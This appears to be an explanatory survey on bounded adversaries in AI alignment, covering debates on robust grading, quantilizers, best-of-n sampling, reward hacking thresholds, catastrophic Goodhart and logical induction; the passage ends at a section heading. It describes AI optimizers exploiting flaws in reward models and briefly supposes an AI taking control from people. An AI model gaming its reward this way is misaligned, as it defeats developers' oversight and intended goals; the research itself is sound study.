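In February 2023, a user of the forum LessWrong asked why the safety properties of powerful AI need to withstand an adversary. A public chatbot has adversaries, because some of its millions of users try to make it misbehave. But if an AI system is trying to defeat its own safety properties, its developers have already made a serious mistake. This is close to Yudkowsky's view, but it suggests the opposite conclusion, that safety need not survive a search for ways to cause harm if developers follow the non-adversarial principle and nothing in the system runs such a search.

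One answer was that ordinary planning is such a search. An agent might have one trained network that proposes actions, another that predicts their results, and a third that scores those results. The agent explores many sequences of actions and takes the one with the highest score. If the scoring network badly overrates some harmful outcomes, the agent will tend to find them because they score highest. Another answer compared this to a role-playing game in which players discover that bread, garlic and a basic healing potion combine into an enormous explosion. They use it to kill every enemy, which ruins the battles the organizer had planned, although they have nothing against the organizer.

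Two participants debated this using "Liemonds", imaginary fake diamonds that are cheap to make in bulk and that an agent's scoring network mistakes for real ones. The skeptic thought that an agent trained to get diamonds would have learned habits that lead to diamonds, such as studying geology or visiting jewelry stores. Making Liemonds takes a different process, which training would not have encouraged the agent to look for. The other participant thought that any agent smart enough to be useful would notice the cheaper method and see nothing wrong with it. Similarly, a person who cares about saving lives might freeze people's heads and later upload their minds into a simulation. Evolution didn't prepare anyone for that idea, but this person sees it as an excellent way to save lives.

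They did agree that an agent that scores every possible future and favors the highest-scoring ones needs a scoring function that can withstand an adversary. The skeptic doubted that capable agents would work like this, and offered an analogy. Suppose a program generates realistic faces, and we draw 10,000 images from it and keep the five that a face detector rates highest. The skeptic expected all five to be faces. A search through all possible images would instead find meaningless patterns that the detector rates even higher, but the generator hardly ever produces those. The other participant accepted this for 10,000 images, but expected that selecting from enough images would eventually turn up patterns that exploit the detector's flaws. By this point, both were discussing how much search a flawed scoring function can withstand, which is a question about a bounded optimizer.

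### Values and graders

In *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argues more generally against the demand for robustness. He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could raise him to care about working hard, or to care only about how she would rate his plans.

The second son becomes a problem once he is smart enough. He might learn that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously gives higher ratings to plans that involve the teacher. Eventually he might find an argument so persuasive that she would give any plan a perfect score. To keep him working, her ratings would have to be right for every plan he could think of. The first son doesn't need perfect ratings, because he isn't trying to get a high rating.

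Turner thinks of values as collections of small influences on decisions. Someone who likes candy might reach for it on sight, plan to buy some when hungry, and salivate on hearing the word. If they stopped salivating at the word, they would still like candy. So values don't have to be exact, in Turner's view, because they guide a person's search for plans rather than serve as the thing the search tries to maximize. He also expects an agent that can think about its own thinking to avoid situations that would distort its judgment. A kind man who knows that he becomes abusive in a particular vacation home has a reason not to go there. In another essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, Turner calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

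One objection is that the problem remains if the AI's idea of a diamond differs from the developer's, because the AI can sincerely pursue its own idea and still do things that the developer regards as exploiting an error. Turner rejects that description. If a parent likes lattes and a child likes mochas, the child isn't searching for errors in the parent's taste. He agrees that an AI with sufficiently different values could be disastrous, such as by taking control away from people. His argument therefore removes one reason for demanding perfect values, but developers still have to get the values roughly right, and it is unclear how close they need to be.

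A commenter named Rohin raised a harder problem. Turner had sketched a program for an agent that values diamonds, and to Rohin it looked like exactly the kind of search for high ratings that Turner was warning against. The program starts with a plan to do nothing, generates five possible changes at a time, and adopts a change if the new plan scores higher on its diamond value, continuing until it can't find an improvement.

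Turner replied that the difference lies in which changes the agent would think of. An agent rewarded in training for high ratings would have learned to propose plans such as studying how the rating system works, while one rewarded for diamonds would propose ways of making diamonds. Rohin answered that the agent's safety then depends on its training history, which Turner's comparison between values and ratings had left out. Turner acknowledged that he was still somewhat confused about where to draw the line and had relied on examples for that reason. A cryptographer would have to settle this, because a security proof must cover every procedure that counts as an adversary, so the definition must make clear which procedures count.

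Another commenter expected highly capable agents to outgrow the kind of values Turner describes. Suppose a pandemic closes the school and the hardworking son moves to a tropical island, where he has recorded lectures and a grandmother who keeps baking cakes. The cues that used to make him work are gone, so to keep working he has to adopt hard work as an explicit goal and plan how to avoid distractions. The commenter thought a superintelligent agent would do this with all its values, combine them into one formula, and maximize it. Any error in the formula would then be as dangerous as an error in a grader.

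Someone else replied that the agent's existing values would lead it to resist replacing them, and that few people give up their childhood values for a theory. An agent that needed a successor could also copy itself exactly, without relying on a formula that might be wrong. Neither side had evidence about how highly capable AI systems behave, so the disagreement rests on intuitions about people.

### Three claims about the adversary

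These debates mix up three claims: that no adversary exists, that there is one with limited power, and that the adversary is unlimited. The earlier example, with one badly overrated option among a billion, shows how much depends on which claim is true:

| Claim | Example of a search | Chance of choosing the overrated option |
|---|---|---|
| There is no adversary | Take one option at random | One in a billion |
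| The adversary is bounded | Take the highest-scoring of a million random options | One in a thousand |
| The adversary is unlimited | Take the highest-scoring of all options | Certain |

If Turner is right, a well-trained agent is not looking for high scores, and the first row is the closest match. But the agent could still fail. One commenter on his essay worried about an AI that learns to value people but concludes that keeping them alive and comatose is good enough. This failure doesn't depend on anyone searching for a flaw, because the AI's idea of valuing people was too vague from the start.

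The argument from planning supports the second claim. It shows that a capable agent may search for high scores without hostility, but no actual agent can examine every possible plan. The shortcuts that models took in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* also support this claim, because those models had limited time and computation.

Nobody in these debates argues that a real AI system will be unlimited in every way. Even *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay that defines a superintelligence as having arbitrarily great cognitive ability or computing resources, treats it as subject to the laws of physics. The argument for the unlimited standard is that nobody knows where the real limits are. The attack on HAWK gives this argument some support, because two years of expert review had missed the attack. But longer keys could have compensated for it, so a bounded standard can sometimes survive a large mistake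 about an adversary's power.

Alignment researchers would need a similar way to add a safety margin, and counting the options an AI examines isn't enough. The one-in-a-thousand figure assumes that the optimizer picks its million options at random. If plans similar to the overrated one also score a little too high, an optimizer that learns from each score could find the overrated plan in far fewer tries.

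## How can an optimizer's power be bounded and measured?

Developers can't tell much about an optimizer's power from a limit on its tries unless they also know how much it can learn from each one. Suppose one of a billion plans is badly overrated. If the optimizer can learn from each score which half of the remaining plans contains the overrated one, it can find that plan in 30 tries, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. If the scores of the other plans give no information about which one is overrated, it needs about half a billion tries on average.

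Developers could limit an optimizer in at least four ways:

| Limit | What it restricts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | How many steps the optimizer can run | A search for a 128-bit key |
| Selection | How far its choices depart from unoptimized ones | Keeping the best of 16 drafts |
| Information | What it knows about the target | An eavesdropper who lacks the key |
| Queries | How often it can test a guess | A cash machine that keeps the card after three wrong PINs |

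A tight limit on one resource can make limits on another irrelevant. A thief with three guesses at a random four-digit PIN succeeds 0.03% of the time, and a supercomputer doesn't improve the odds. A supercomputer wouldn't help against a one-time pad either, because the ciphertext reveals nothing about the message's content. A cipher with a short key, however, relies on the attacker having limited computation.

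### Bits of optimization

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed measuring an optimizer's power by how small a share of all possible outcomes it would like at least as much as the one it got. The power in bits is log₂(1/share), so an outcome in the top 1/1,024 counts as 10 bits, and one in the top millionth counts as about 20.

An optimizer's measured power depends on how likely each outcome would be without it. A decent sonnet is extremely unlikely as a random string of letters, but not as a poem by a professional poet. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of several proposed measures, assumes a default distribution, which describes what would happen if the optimizer did nothing or took some default action.

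Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay objected that the measure ignores the number of trials and the difficulty of the search. Climbing a single hill seems to take less power than finding the highest of many peaks, even if the targets are equally small. Yudkowsky replied that this is a question about effort, which depends on who is searching, because a problem that is hard for one mind may be trivial for another.

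The same amount of optimization can take very different amounts of computation. Suppose only one of 2¹²⁸ possible strings opens a vault. Anyone who opens it has achieved 128 bits of optimization. A thief who guesses blindly needs about 2¹²⁷ tries on average, so a limit on computation would stop the thief. It would not stop the owner, who knows the string and needs only one try.

A limit on information doesn't cap selection either. Wentworth asked how many bits of optimization an agent can gain from observing one bit. In *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, dr s (2023) answers "arbitrarily many", using the example of a rule that takes effect when the start of an action matches an observation. Suppose a machine sets 1,000 switches correctly if someone enters the bit shown on a screen, and at random if they enter the wrong one. Someone who can't see the screen guesses correctly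 half the time and averages about 500 bits of optimization. Someone who can see it gets 1,000 bits every time. With more switches, the same bit of information would add even more optimization.

### Best-of-n sampling

Yudkowsky's measure scores one outcome. To measure a procedure that produces many outputs, researchers usually compare its output distribution P with a base distribution Q, such as that of a language model's answers before any optimization. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over the outputs x that the procedure produces. It is zero if the procedure changes nothing. If the procedure always gives the same answer, and the base model gives that answer one time in eight, the divergence is ln 8, which is 2.08 nats or 3 bits.

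In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and a reward model, a network trained to score answers, picks the one it rates highest. The divergence has a simple formula. Let v be the fraction of all possible answers that score below a given answer. For a random answer, v is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The winner's v is below some level only if all n answers are below it, which has probability vⁿ, so the winner has density nvⁿ⁻¹. The density for a random answer is 1, so nvⁿ⁻¹ is also the ratio whose logarithm we need to average:

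∫₀¹ nvⁿ⁻¹ ln(nvⁿ⁻¹) dv = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, this is 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835 nats, or about 2.6 bits. For n = 1,000,000, it is 13.816 − 1.000 = 12.816 nats, or about 18.5 bits. Increasing n by a factor of 62,500 therefore increases the divergence by a factor of only about seven.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula is exact when scores vary continuously and an upper bound otherwise. For example, if a model has only two possible answers, each with probability 1/2, the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples it draws. The density nvⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds n, so best-of-n can't make any answer more than n times as likely as before.

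### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed an agent around this kind of limit and called it a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her proposal. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, perhaps weighted by how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, then picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping the relative odds from the base distribution.

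Suppose the utility function leaves out some cost c(a), such as damage to other people, which is never negative. Let γ(a) be the base probability of action a and P(a) the quantilizer's probability of choosing it. The top fraction has a total base probability of q, so the quantilizer divides the probabilities in it by q to make them add up to 1, and gives every other action probability zero. Therefore:

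- P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action.
- P(a)c(a) ≤ γ(a)c(a)/q, because the cost is not negative.
- The expected cost under P is at most 1/q times the expected cost under γ, by adding up over all actions.

If ordinary actions cause $10 of hidden damage on average, a quantilizer that samples from the top 10% of those actions causes an average of at most $100, and one that samples from the top 1% causes an average of at most $1,000. If people would take some disastrous action one time in a million, the top-1% quantilizer takes it at most one time in 10,000.

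The bound holds even if nobody knows what the hidden cost is, and its proof doesn't depend on computing time. It would still hold if the agent ranked every action perfectly and an unlimited adversary chose the utility function to cause the most damage. It is therefore an information-theoretic guarantee about an optimizer with bounded selection. Like the secrecy of a one-time pad, it requires honest randomness. If the agent could influence the random draw, it could always choose the worst action in the top fraction.

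Best-of-n has the same kind of guarantee, with n in place of 1/q. In the earlier example of one overrated option in a billion, the best of a million samples had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being that option, which is almost exactly the most this bound allows. Taylor showed that quantilizing achieves the highest expected utility of any strategy with the same limit on cost. For instance, a random pick from the top sixteenth is on average at the 96.9th percentile, while the best of 16 samples is on average at the 94.1st.

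The guarantee gets weaker much faster than the benefit grows. If utilities follow a bell curve, the trade looks like this:

| Fraction sampled, q | Largest possible increase in expected cost | Average gain in utility, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 0 |
| 10% | 10 times | 1.75 |
| 1% | 100 times | 2.67 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 times | 3.37 |
| One in a million | 1,000,000 times | 4.95 |

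Quantilization also partly addresses a common objection to agents that settle for a good result, which is that they might build a ruthless maximizer to get it. If people would build one one time in ten million, a top-1% quantilizer would do so at most one time in 100,000.

But the guarantee depends on the base distribution, and Taylor found cases where quantilizers do badly, such as repeated decisions. Suppose an agent writes a ten-line program and picks each line from the top 10%. If each line does separate damage, the total expected damage rises at most tenfold. If the damage comes from a particular combination of ten lines, each choice can make that combination ten times as likely, so expected damage can rise by a factor of up to 10¹⁰. Quantilizing the whole program at once would limit the increase to tenfold, but the agent would have to rank entire programs rather than lines.

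A quantilizer can also do badly when ordinary actions have large good and bad effects that roughly cancel out. If an average action does 1,000 units of unforeseen good and 999 of unforeseen harm, the top-1% quantilizer might do up to 99,900 units of harm, and nothing guarantees that it preserves the good.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Developers who train language models usually limit the divergence rather than the largest increase in any one probability. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model on people's preferences, then train the language model to score higher while penalizing divergence from the base model. But the divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when a rare answer becomes much more common. For example, best-of-16 can raise the chance of a one-in-a-million answer to at most 16 in a million, but another policy with the same divergence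 of 1.835 nats could raise it to about one in six.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this defeats the penalty when errors in the proxy are heavy-tailed. For any target average score and any limit on divergence above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit. Suppose the base model's chance of getting a proxy score above t is 1/t², so its chance of scoring above a million is one in a trillion. A policy that raises this chance to one in 10,000, and otherwise behaves like the base model, adds at least 100 to the average score with a divergence of only about 0.0017 nats. If the policy aims for scores above a billion instead, it needs to reach them only once in ten million times for the same gain, and the divergence falls to about 0.0000024 nats.

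This policy is useless because it almost always behaves like the base model and its extreme scores are errors. Kwa and colleagues call it "catastrophic Goodhart" when optimization pushes the proxy arbitrarily high but leaves true utility no better than the base model's.

A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% could not follow this policy, which makes the rare answers 100 million times as likely. But limiting selection in this way doesn't make a bad proxy useful. Kwa and colleagues also studied an agent that accepts any output scoring above a threshold. If the error is independent of the true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average utility of the accepted outputs approaches the base model's average as the threshold rises. A quantilizer with a very small q would then have only a weak guarantee against harm and no gain in average utility. If the error is independent and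 has a light enough tail, average utility rises without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi found the same division between heavy and light tails.

Language reward models seem to be on the safer side of this division. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of sequences with two open models and found mostly light tails. They then searched directly for text that one model overrated. A policy that used the best result 1% of the time would have diverged by more than 13 nats and raised average reward by only about 0.02. Kwa and colleagues warn that future sources of reward may have heavier tails and that errors in practice are probably not independent of utility.

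### How much selection is too much?

Dependent errors can cause trouble without heavy tails. Suppose an answer's true value equals its percentile under the reward model, from 0 to 1, except that the top 5% of answers are worthless because they exploit a flaw. The average true value of best-of-n is then n/(n + 1) × 0.95ⁿ⁺¹:

| Samples, n | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.39 |
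| 100 | 0.006 |

Drawing four samples is best, and drawing 16 is worse than not optimizing at all. If the flaw affected only the top 0.1%, drawing 31 would be best. Developers can't tell which case they are in from the proxy score alone, because it keeps rising in both.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that under common conditions the true reward has at most one turning point as n grows. If the reward rises and then falls, they call the peak the hacking threshold. In their experiments, they trained small reward models on preference labels from a better reward model, with a quarter of the labels wrong. The true reward rose and then fell in some runs. When the proxy conflicted with the true reward from the start, the unoptimized model was the best policy.

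They also wrote an algorithm to find the threshold, but it needs true rewards for a sample of answers. That is practical if a slower and better judge is available. It is much less practical when nobody can reliably judge the answers, which is when developers need the threshold most.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the same pattern when language models answered school mathematics problems, which have clear right answers. The accuracy of standard best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew. The paper's remedy trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When this network predicts poorly, the answer is probably unusual, so the method lowers the answer's score. With this change, accuracy kept improving as n grew. The method follows the same logic as the grader that scores unchecked plans below checked ones.

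### More optimization needs more data

A better proxy allows more optimization, but improving a proxy takes information about what people want. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much. In their model, the true rewards of answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and developers learn about them from M comparisons between pairs of answers. If K is the limit on divergence in nats and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the average gain in true reward is at most

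σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two limits caps the gain. Best-of-16 has a K of 1.835, so it can gain at most 1.9 standard deviations, while the best of a million can gain at most 5.1. For the data not to be the tighter limit, developers need about 184,000 relevant comparisons for the best of a million and 184 million for the best of a billion. The data must therefore grow in proportion to the number of samples, which means exponentially with K.

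The model makes the strong assumption that rewards are independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Real reward models do generalize, so Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with them. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the "true" preferences, and smaller models learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable reward grew roughly as the square root of log M. For the smallest reward model, log M fit about equally well, but either way the reward grew far more slowly than M or its square root.

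Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a more pessimistic result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* for a highly capable agent that chooses actions only for their outcomes. They call performance catastrophic only if it falls below a threshold between two baselines. The better baseline is the performance of an agent that knows nothing and so does little harm, like an untrained robot that falls over. The worse is that of a capable agent that pursues an objective unrelated to what people want.

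Marklund and colleagues proved a lower bound on the mutual information between the true objective and any proxy that keeps the agent above the threshold. The bound is the product of two factors. One grows with the number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome. The other is 1 divided by the chance that the agent can bring about a given outcome, because the proxy must specify other safe outcomes in case the agent can't reach the first.

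For example, suppose the threshold is 0.5, optimizing an unrelated objective corresponds to a value of 0.001 in the formula, and any given outcome is attainable one time in a billion. The bound is then about 4 billion bits, which is only half a gigabyte. But a comparison between two answers provides at most one bit, so developers would need at least 4 billion comparisons. Marklund and colleagues consider far larger numbers, with terabytes to specify a single outcome and perhaps billions of outcomes.

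The main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. A second version allows groups of outcomes with the same value, but knowing one group's value still gives no information about another's. People's preferences are surely more regular than that, so the theorem shows that some regularity is necessary, not that a safe objective is unattainable.

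Marklund and colleagues also found a reason to limit selection. Under mild conditions, for any information limit above zero, there is a proxy within that limit that does better than an uninformed agent when optimized by some amount. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, guarantees that a useful setting exists but doesn't identify it.

### The missing security parameter

In cryptography, raising the security parameter greatly increases the computation needed for an attack but adds very little to the computation needed for encryption. A phone can therefore protect a message from a government's computers. If someone finds a better attack, as AI systems did in 2026, a longer key can often restore the lost security.

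The closest equivalent to key length in alignment is a quantilizer's q. Developers can choose q in advance without estimating the agent's intelligence. But raising q to make the agent safer also makes it less useful, and at q = 1 it only imitates its base distribution. A longer key, by contrast, doesn't make the encrypted message any less useful to its recipient.

Collecting more preference data doesn't have this drawback, but it puts the burden on developers when it should fall on the optimizer. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, developers who want to benefit from a thousand times as many samples need about a thousand times as many comparisons, so their work has to grow as fast as the optimizer's. They may still fall behind, because a trained model can reach the same divergence as best-of-a-billion sampling without drawing a billion samples each time.

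Cryptographers also publish a key size before an attacker appears, and anyone can challenge it. The hacking threshold differs for every pair of language model and reward model, and Khalaf and colleagues can find it only by measuring the true reward. A developer who trains a more capable model has to measure the threshold again.

### Physical limits

The laws of physics provide a bound fixed in advance. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy, proportional to temperature. At the temperature of empty space, about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the Sun's entire output for a year would be enough for about 2¹⁸⁸ erasures. If testing a key erases at least one bit, trying every 256-bit key would take the Sun's entire output for about 250 billion billion years.

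Even this bound has exceptions. Computers that never erase information could in principle use less energy than Landauer's limit, and a large quantum computer could search 2²⁵⁶ keys in about 2¹²⁸ steps. The bound is still a useful fallback for ciphers, because designers can choose keys long enough to leave a margin for both exceptions.

An energy limit is far too loose for alignment. A proxy with a flaw in its top 0.1% starts to mislead after 31 samples, so limiting an optimizer to 2¹⁸⁸ samples doesn't help. An energy limit also restricts only computation, so it has no effect on an optimizer that already knows where the flaw is. Yudkowsky's omnipotence test at least doesn't require choosing a number.

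Physics also limits prediction, sometimes tightly. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If errors double every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only about 20 days. Even a very capable optimizer would therefore struggle with a plan that depended on the exact weather two months later. But it could often avoid such plans, or keep taking measurements and correct its course. The limit matters most when an optimizer has to commit to a plan and can't observe the results, so developers could tighten the limit by restricting what the optimizer sees after it acts.

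## Which standards of rational belief have been restated for bounded adversaries?

Philosophers have long defined rational belief using a game against an adversarial bettor. Suppose a forecaster will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains tomorrow, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. A bettor who sells the forecaster both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out exactly $1, whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees the bettor a profit is called a Dutch book. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used Dutch books to argue that rational beliefs must obey the laws of probability.

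The forecaster may lose to a bettor who knows more mathematics. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, imagines a friend who sees the license plate 7614829 and offers odds of 10 to 1 that the number isn't prime. About 6.3% of numbers near that size are prime. Since this one is odd, the chance doubles, and since it isn't divisible by 3 or 5, the chance rises by further factors of 3/2 and 5/4, to about 24%. (Kosoy rounds earlier and gets 22%.) At 10 to 1, the bet is worth taking if the chance is above 9%, but a forecaster who takes it loses because 7614829 is 271 × 28,099.

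De Finetti's standard rules out an estimate of 24%, even though it seems sensible for someone without a calculator. A bettor who knew the factors could sell tickets on "prime" for 24 cents each at no risk, so the only safe price is zero. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) concludes that a reasoner who wants to avoid every such Dutch book must be logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. No program can decide, for every statement of arithmetic, whether it follows from the usual axioms, so no reasoner that a computer could run can meet this standard.

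### Logical induction

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues kept the betting game but allowed only efficient bettors. Every day, their reasoner publishes prices for sentences in a formal language, such as statements of arithmetic. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 24 cents expresses a probability of 24%. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences.

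The adversaries are traders, which are programs that decide each day what to buy and sell at that day's prices. The reasoner has to accept every trade. An efficient trader may run for longer on later days, but the number of steps it takes on day n must be at most polynomial in n.

Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings under every assignment of "true" and "false" that is compatible with the sentences proved so far. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed loss but rise without limit. Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $4.50 before then. By day 1,000 it has paid $500 for shares worth $1,000, and its profit keeps growing.

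A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. If the theorem prover shows that at least one of two sentences is true, and their shares cost 20 and 30 cents, a trader can buy one of each for 50 cents, and the pair is certain to be worth at least $1.

A market that no efficient trader exploits is a logical inductor. Such markets exist, and Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that produces one:

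1. List every efficient trader, by pairing each program with each polynomial time limit and cutting the program off when its time runs out.
2. Give each trader a budget, and shrink any trade that could lose more than the trader has left.
3. Merge the traders into one big trader, giving less weight to those further down the list and to those with larger budgets. The weights keep the big trader's total losses below $2.
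4. On day n, search for prices at which the big trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

The big trader can never gain more than $1 in total, the sum of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …. If any single trader could win without limit, the big trader would too, because it copies that trader's bets at a fixed fraction of their size and its losses from copying the others are limited. So no efficient trader exploits the market.

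Step 4 needs one more rule, because some sentences refer to the market itself, such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". A trader should buy this sentence when its price is below 50 cents, because it is then true, and sell it otherwise. If a trader switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, there would be no price at which it did neither. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require trades to change continuously with prices, so that a trader who buys at one price and sells at another does neither at some price in between. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that suitable prices exist, and the algorithm finds them by brute force.

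### A distant digit of pi

Suppose the market prices one sentence a day of the form "this digit of pi is a 7". The digits' positions grow so fast that neither the traders nor the market can compute each digit on the day its sentence is priced, though the theorem prover eventually determines every one.

Suppose the price stayed at 15 cents. A trader could sell a share, wait for the digit, then sell another. The trader would collect 15 cents per share and, since about one digit in ten is a 7, pay out an average of 10 cents, making about $50 over 1,000 shares. If the price stayed at 5 cents, a buyer would make the same profit. The price of each new sentence must therefore approach 10 cents. It stays near 10 cents until the market has information about that digit, and eventually goes to $1 or zero.

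An unlimited trader would do much better, because it could compute every digit immediately. At a price of 10 cents a share, it would gain 90 cents by buying a share on the tenth of days when the digit is a 7, and 10 cents by selling one on the other days, for an average of 18 cents a day. The market therefore still meets the bounded standard even though it fails the classical one every day.

The figure of 10 cents assumes that no efficient trader can pick out the 7s better than by chance, which nobody has proved about pi. If that were false, a stream cipher built on the digits of pi would be broken. A logical inductor would still meet its definition, but its prices would have to reflect the pattern.

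### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that people had wanted from a theory of mathematical uncertainty. They designed their algorithm to be computable and hard to exploit, which are two of the 17, and proved that ten others follow. For example, the price of each sentence converges, and the limiting prices satisfy the laws of probability.

A logical inductor can also price a statement accurately before it is proved. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. The theorem prover can check each case only by running the program, which might take a million days for the hundredth input. For large enough n, a logical inductor gives "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" a price near $1 by day n, long before the check finishes. The prices of the three separate outputs also approach a total of $1, before anyone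 knows which is correct.

Many results follow from this one condition, which is evidence that it captures something real about good reasoning. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests applying it to games between programs that can read each other's code. A program could assign a probability to the sentence "my opponent will cooperate" while it is still looking for a proof.

But all of these guarantees concern the long run. Someone could set every price to zero on day 23, and the market would still be a logical inductor, because a finite number of bad days never gives a trader unlimited profit. Cryptographers can say that an attack of t steps has an advantage of at most ε, but no similar bound is available for the prices on a given day.

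There is also no general way to compute how long to wait. Suppose a formula gave, for any provable sentence, a day after which its price would stay above 99 cents, another day for 99.9 cents, and so on. The price of an unprovable sentence always settles below $1, so it would eventually be too low for one of these thresholds after the given day. We could then determine whether any sentence was provable by searching for a proof while checking for such a price, which is impossible for the same reason that logical omniscience is.

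The algorithm is also far too slow to be practical, and it can't direct its computation toward a particular question that someone needs answered. Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as a theoretical ideal, not meant for practical use. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and no useful estimate of how much computation a task needs. Developers would want both when predicting what an AI system can do.

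### Estimates with the smallest error

Kosoy starts from a narrower problem, in which questions come from a known distribution and each has a definite yes-or-no answer. A probability estimate p has a squared error of (1 − p)² if the answer is yes and p² if it is no. If 24% of similar numbers are prime, the average error is 0.24(1 − p)² + 0.76p², which is smallest at p = 0.24. A forecaster who wants to minimize the average squared error therefore has no reason to exaggerate.

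A polynomial-time estimator is optimal if no other polynomial-time estimator has an average squared error that is lower by more than a negligible amount. If the question is whether the number on a license plate is prime, the optimal estimator gives the right answer, because computers can test this efficiently. However, if one-way functions exist, someone can publish a puzzle that determines a secret bit, but from which no efficient procedure can guess the bit noticeably better than chance. The best efficient estimate of that bit is 1/2, with a squared error of 0.25, while an unlimited estimator has an error of zero.

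Kosoy's estimates behave much like ordinary probabilities, even though they concern questions whose answers are already fixed. Under some technical conditions, events with estimates near 30% happen about 30% of the time, and the estimates for two events that can't both happen can be added. In one class of cases, the estimates for two events can also be multiplied if no efficient procedure can use one event to predict the other.

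Some problems have no optimal estimator. Kosoy proves that one exists, in a suitable sense, when an efficient program can generate sample questions together with estimates of their answers that are right on average. The proof builds the estimator by running every short program on a set of samples and using the one with the smallest error. With programs of up to 10 bits and 10,000 samples, the estimator must run 2,047 programs on each sample, about 20 million runs in total, before it answers a question.

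### Decisions without logical omniscience

Beliefs are often useful only because they guide decisions, and assuming logical omniscience when making decisions can lead to a contradiction. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent choosing between two boxes. The first pays 50 cents. The second pays $1 if the agent's program chooses the first box, and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew it would choose the first box would know the second was worth $1 and choose that instead. If it knew it would choose the second, it would know the second was worthless and choose the first. So no deterministic agent can know what both boxes are worth and always choose the better one.

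Oesterheld and colleagues replace omniscience with a test of hypotheses. In each round, the agent makes a choice and estimates its reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. A hypothesis is a program that recommends a choice and promises a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have followed its advice often enough to show that it falls short, by a total that grows without limit.

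In the two-box problem, one hypothesis recommends taking the first box and predicts a reward of 0.5. This prediction is always correct, so the agent can't keep rejecting the hypothesis and must eventually estimate its own reward at 0.5 or more. Because the agent must not overestimate, it also has to earn 0.5 on average, which it can do only by taking the first box nearly every time.

The same reasoning applies to bets on pi. In each round, the agent can take a known payment x or the value of a distant binary digit of pi. One hypothesis recommends the payment and promises x, while another recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the digits look random to the agent, following either hypothesis earns at least the promised amount on average. The agent's estimate must eventually be at least as high as the better promise, and the same holds for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. The agent therefore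 learns to take the digit when x is below 0.5 and the payment when x is above 0.5.

The agent can meet both conditions by running an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The highest bidder pays its bid, makes the choice for that round and keeps the reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. Small allowances let even bankrupt hypotheses try again occasionally. In round n, the i-th hypothesis might receive 1/(n × i²). In round 1,000, the allowances for all hypotheses total less than 0.002, so they hardly affect the average, but each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit over time.

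Like logical induction, this theory guarantees nothing about any particular decision. It also barely constrains how such agents will treat each other. Two of them can learn to cooperate in a game where standard theory predicts that both will defect, but nearly any outcome that gives each agent more than it could guarantee itself is possible.

### Predictions that pass a set of tests

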